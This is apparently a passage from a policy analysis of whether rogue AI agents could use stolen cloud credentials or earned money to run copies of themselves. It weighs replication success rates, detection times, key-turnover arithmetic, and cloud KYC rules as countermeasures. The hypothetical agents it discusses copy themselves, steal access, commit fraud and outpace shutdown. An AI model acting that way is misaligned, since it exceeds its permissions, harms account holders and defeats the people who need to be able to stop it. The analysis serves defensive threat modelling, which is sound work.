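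AWS's quarantine doesn't affect existing machines, so once the machine is running, how long it stays up matters more than how long the key works. Air and colleagues point out that a finished copy needs nothing from outside to answer requests. On a stolen cloud account, however, it still needs the cloud company to keep the machine on and the victim to keep paying.

The population formula works here too, with machines in place of keys. If we assume that one A100 GPU can run a small model fast enough for ten agents, 1,000 agents need 100 machines. Air and colleagues cite a Mandiant figure that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If each machine lasts ten days, the agents have to start ten new ones a day, or 100 a day if owners notice the extra charge within a day.

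They would also have to allow for failures. Of the 28 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of a target machine, 16 ended with a working copy. This rate is the more relevant one for a stolen account, because the agent doesn't have to break in. At 57%, an agent would need about 18 attempts a day to add ten new machines.

Air and colleagues compare the ten days it takes to detect an intrusion with the 30 to 60 minutes it takes an agent to copy itself, and conclude that copies could appear faster than people could find and stop them. This assumes the agents always have somewhere to put the next copy, but the same paper says suitable machines are scarce, so finding one would take longer than copying. Detection may also take less than ten days, because that figure covers intrusions in general and a GPU server may stand out sooner on the bill of a company that has never rented one.

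Thickstun calls the idea of a capable model spreading from machine to machine "completely unrealistic", because such models need huge data centres. He also said that evidence of models copying themselves to other systems would make the fear more realistic. Palisade had published some such evidence in May 2026, though with small models and servers built to be easy targets. His hardware objection is stronger for a service with millions of users than for a single copy. One or two servers with eight H100s each can hold a trillion-parameter model, by the earlier estimate. Closed models may be larger, and an agent based on one would first have to steal its weights. Air and colleagues expect that barrier to weaken, since an agent could switch to a smaller model or train one to imitate its own.

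### An agent that steals only until it can pay

An agent could also use a stolen key to earn money, then rent compute as an ordinary customer. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology. He says in Gulf News that an agent running on outside hardware is hard to switch off because either it is paying for the service itself or "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there".

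An agent whose model costs $144 a day has to earn only $6 an hour to cover it, and a small model on its own A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour. A stolen key that works for eight hours gives the agent $48 of compute while it looks for an income, and one that works for three weeks gives it about $3,000. How long a model needs to start earning $6 an hour without a legal identity is an open question, though fraud may well be quicker than honest work.

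When this period ends, the agent faces the sign-up checks it avoided at the beginning, so theft has only postponed account vetting. Those checks would matter most for this agent because it wants an account that nobody will revoke.

The published AWS checks are not very demanding, and an agent that fails them can go back to stealing credentials or buy from a mixer.

### Why assessors disagree

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) is the usual starting point for this debate. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

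AI developers have since given the ability to replicate less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and left it out of the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. We can infer little about stolen accounts from these decisions, because a developer may drop a threshold if it thinks the danger is remote or that the same models would reach other thresholds first.

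The argument that theft simply defeats account vetting is that the victims are legitimate customers. METR, a real organisation with a legitimate need for large amounts of AI, would have passed even the most thorough identity check, and the thieves would still have taken about $600,000 of compute. Every verified customer is a possible way in, and a provider with a million of them will have some who leave a key on a web page. Stricter vetting doesn't close any of these routes, and it may make verified accounts more valuable to steal. Company accounts already sell for more than personal ones on underground forums.

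However, stolen accounts are an unreliable source of compute for a rogue agent. No theft with both a known bill and a known ending lasted longer than three weeks. A population of agents would constantly need new keys, have to outbid human criminals for them, and become more visible as it grew. On this view, vetting succeeds if it forces agents to depend on such an unreliable source. Thickstun thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely any time soon, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that it could be six to 12 months away. Neither was specifically discussing stolen credentials.

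The case against theft is weakened because the three-week limit covers only thefts that somebody noticed. If an agent that spends $144 a day could stay on a large company's account for a year, 1,000 agents with a key each would need fewer than three new keys a day, compared with 48 a day if each key lasted three weeks.

How far credential theft defeats account vetting may also depend on whether the agent has its own model weights. Only an agent that has them can leave a copy running after the stolen key stops working. Air and colleagues warn that once agents start to replicate on outside machines "there is no single off switch". The distinction between agents with and without weights explains much of the disagreement, because people who worry about stolen accounts tend to imagine an agent with its own weights, while nearly all the evidence that access is brief comes from thefts of model access.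 But having the weights is not enough, because the agent also needs GPU quota to run them.

Two sceptics quoted in Gulf News would question whether any of this describes a rogue AI. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents that attacked Hugging Face "did exactly what they were trained to do", and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the incident negligence. If they are right, better isolation inside AI companies would prevent more harm than better checks at cloud companies. But even if an agent gets loose through negligence, it can still use a stolen key.

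### Checking again when an account wants more

The obvious remedy is for the provider to repeat part of its vetting when someone uses an account to request GPUs, enable a model for the first time or accept a new paid agreement. The provider would ask the owner to confirm the action through a phone number or login that the stolen credential doesn't give access to.

This would work best against an agent that runs on its own weights, because such an agent usually has to request GPU quota. It would also help the companies in Mandiant's cases that had never used AI services before an intruder enabled them. It would not stop a thief from using a stolen key for a model the victim already uses, so it would not have affected METR's theft. It would also fail if the thief controlled the administrator's email or phone.

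The confirmation check would take up honest customers' time. Suppose one GPU request in 1,000 comes from a thief and each confirmation takes five minutes. The check would then take about 83 hours of other people's time for every thief it stopped. At $100 an hour, that is $8,300, or about what one stolen server costs over nine days at $960 a day. If the thief wanted 30 servers, the check would prevent that much loss in about seven hours.

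A provider that made this calculation would confirm large requests and let small ones through. That would protect its customers from the worst bills, but an agent with a small model would most likely request only one GPU, at $24 to $48 a day, and the provider would let that through. To stop such an agent, the provider would have to confirm every account's first GPU request, whatever its size. First requests are much rarer than requests in general, so the burden might be acceptable, but no provider has published a trial.

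Customers can do part of this themselves. Google advises them to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security event, according to TechRadar. They can also deny the keys that ordinary programs use permission to request quota, so that a thief with one of those keys cannot request it.

### Rules on identifying cloud customers

The US government has considered making cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The plan began with an executive order in January 2021, and the Department of Commerce asked for comments that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is the draft the department published in January 2024. Comments on it closed on 29 April 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

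The draft rule never took effect, as far as the public record shows. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. The Commerce Department appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn it since.

Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* says the draft rule would require a cloud company to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP address. The company would then have to form a reasonable belief about the true identity of the customer and of anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* explains that a company that could not do so might refuse or close the account, monitor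 it more closely, or offer a restricted one in the meantime.

This sort of verification would be useless against a stolen credential, because the victim would already have passed it. It would make it harder for an agent to become a paying customer, although even a restricted account might be enough to run the agent's program. An agent could also claim to be American. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* points out that providers would therefore have to ask US customers for proof as well. CDT, a digital-rights group, considered this a drawback of the rule, but it would help stop rogue agents, which could otherwise avoid the check by ticking a box.

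A less prominent part of the draft bears more directly on theft. It would require providers to keep the internet address, date and time of each access to a foreign customer's account. These records could help investigators separate a thief's use from the owner's and find other accounts used from the same address. CDT objected to keeping so much data for so long and warned that the rule might conflict with European privacy law.

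The other is an exemption from the identification rules, which a provider could request if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse of its services, according to Cozen O'Connor. A programme that monitored existing accounts for misuse would do more against credential theft than the identity checks it replaced, but whether an approved programme included such monitoring would depend on its details.

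Neither part would necessarily apply to the companies that matter in most LLMjacking cases. CDT describes the covered services as processing, storage, networks and other basic resources on which customers run software. A developer that sells only access to its own models may not fit that description.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips did take effect, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on advanced chips. Chip suppliers must keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

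This rule would not catch a stolen account, for two reasons. The data centre operator asks where the customer's company and its parent have their headquarters, and on a stolen account the answer is the victim's. The threshold is also far above what a rogue agent needs. A thief spending at METR's rate could rent about 240 H100s, roughly a third of the threshold, and the 100 A100s in the example of 1,000 agents would be about 4% of it.

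The rule may still change. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already supply significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has legal authority for the whole rule, since Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted that authority. Lowering the threshold would bring in many more data centres, but they would still be checking the account holder.
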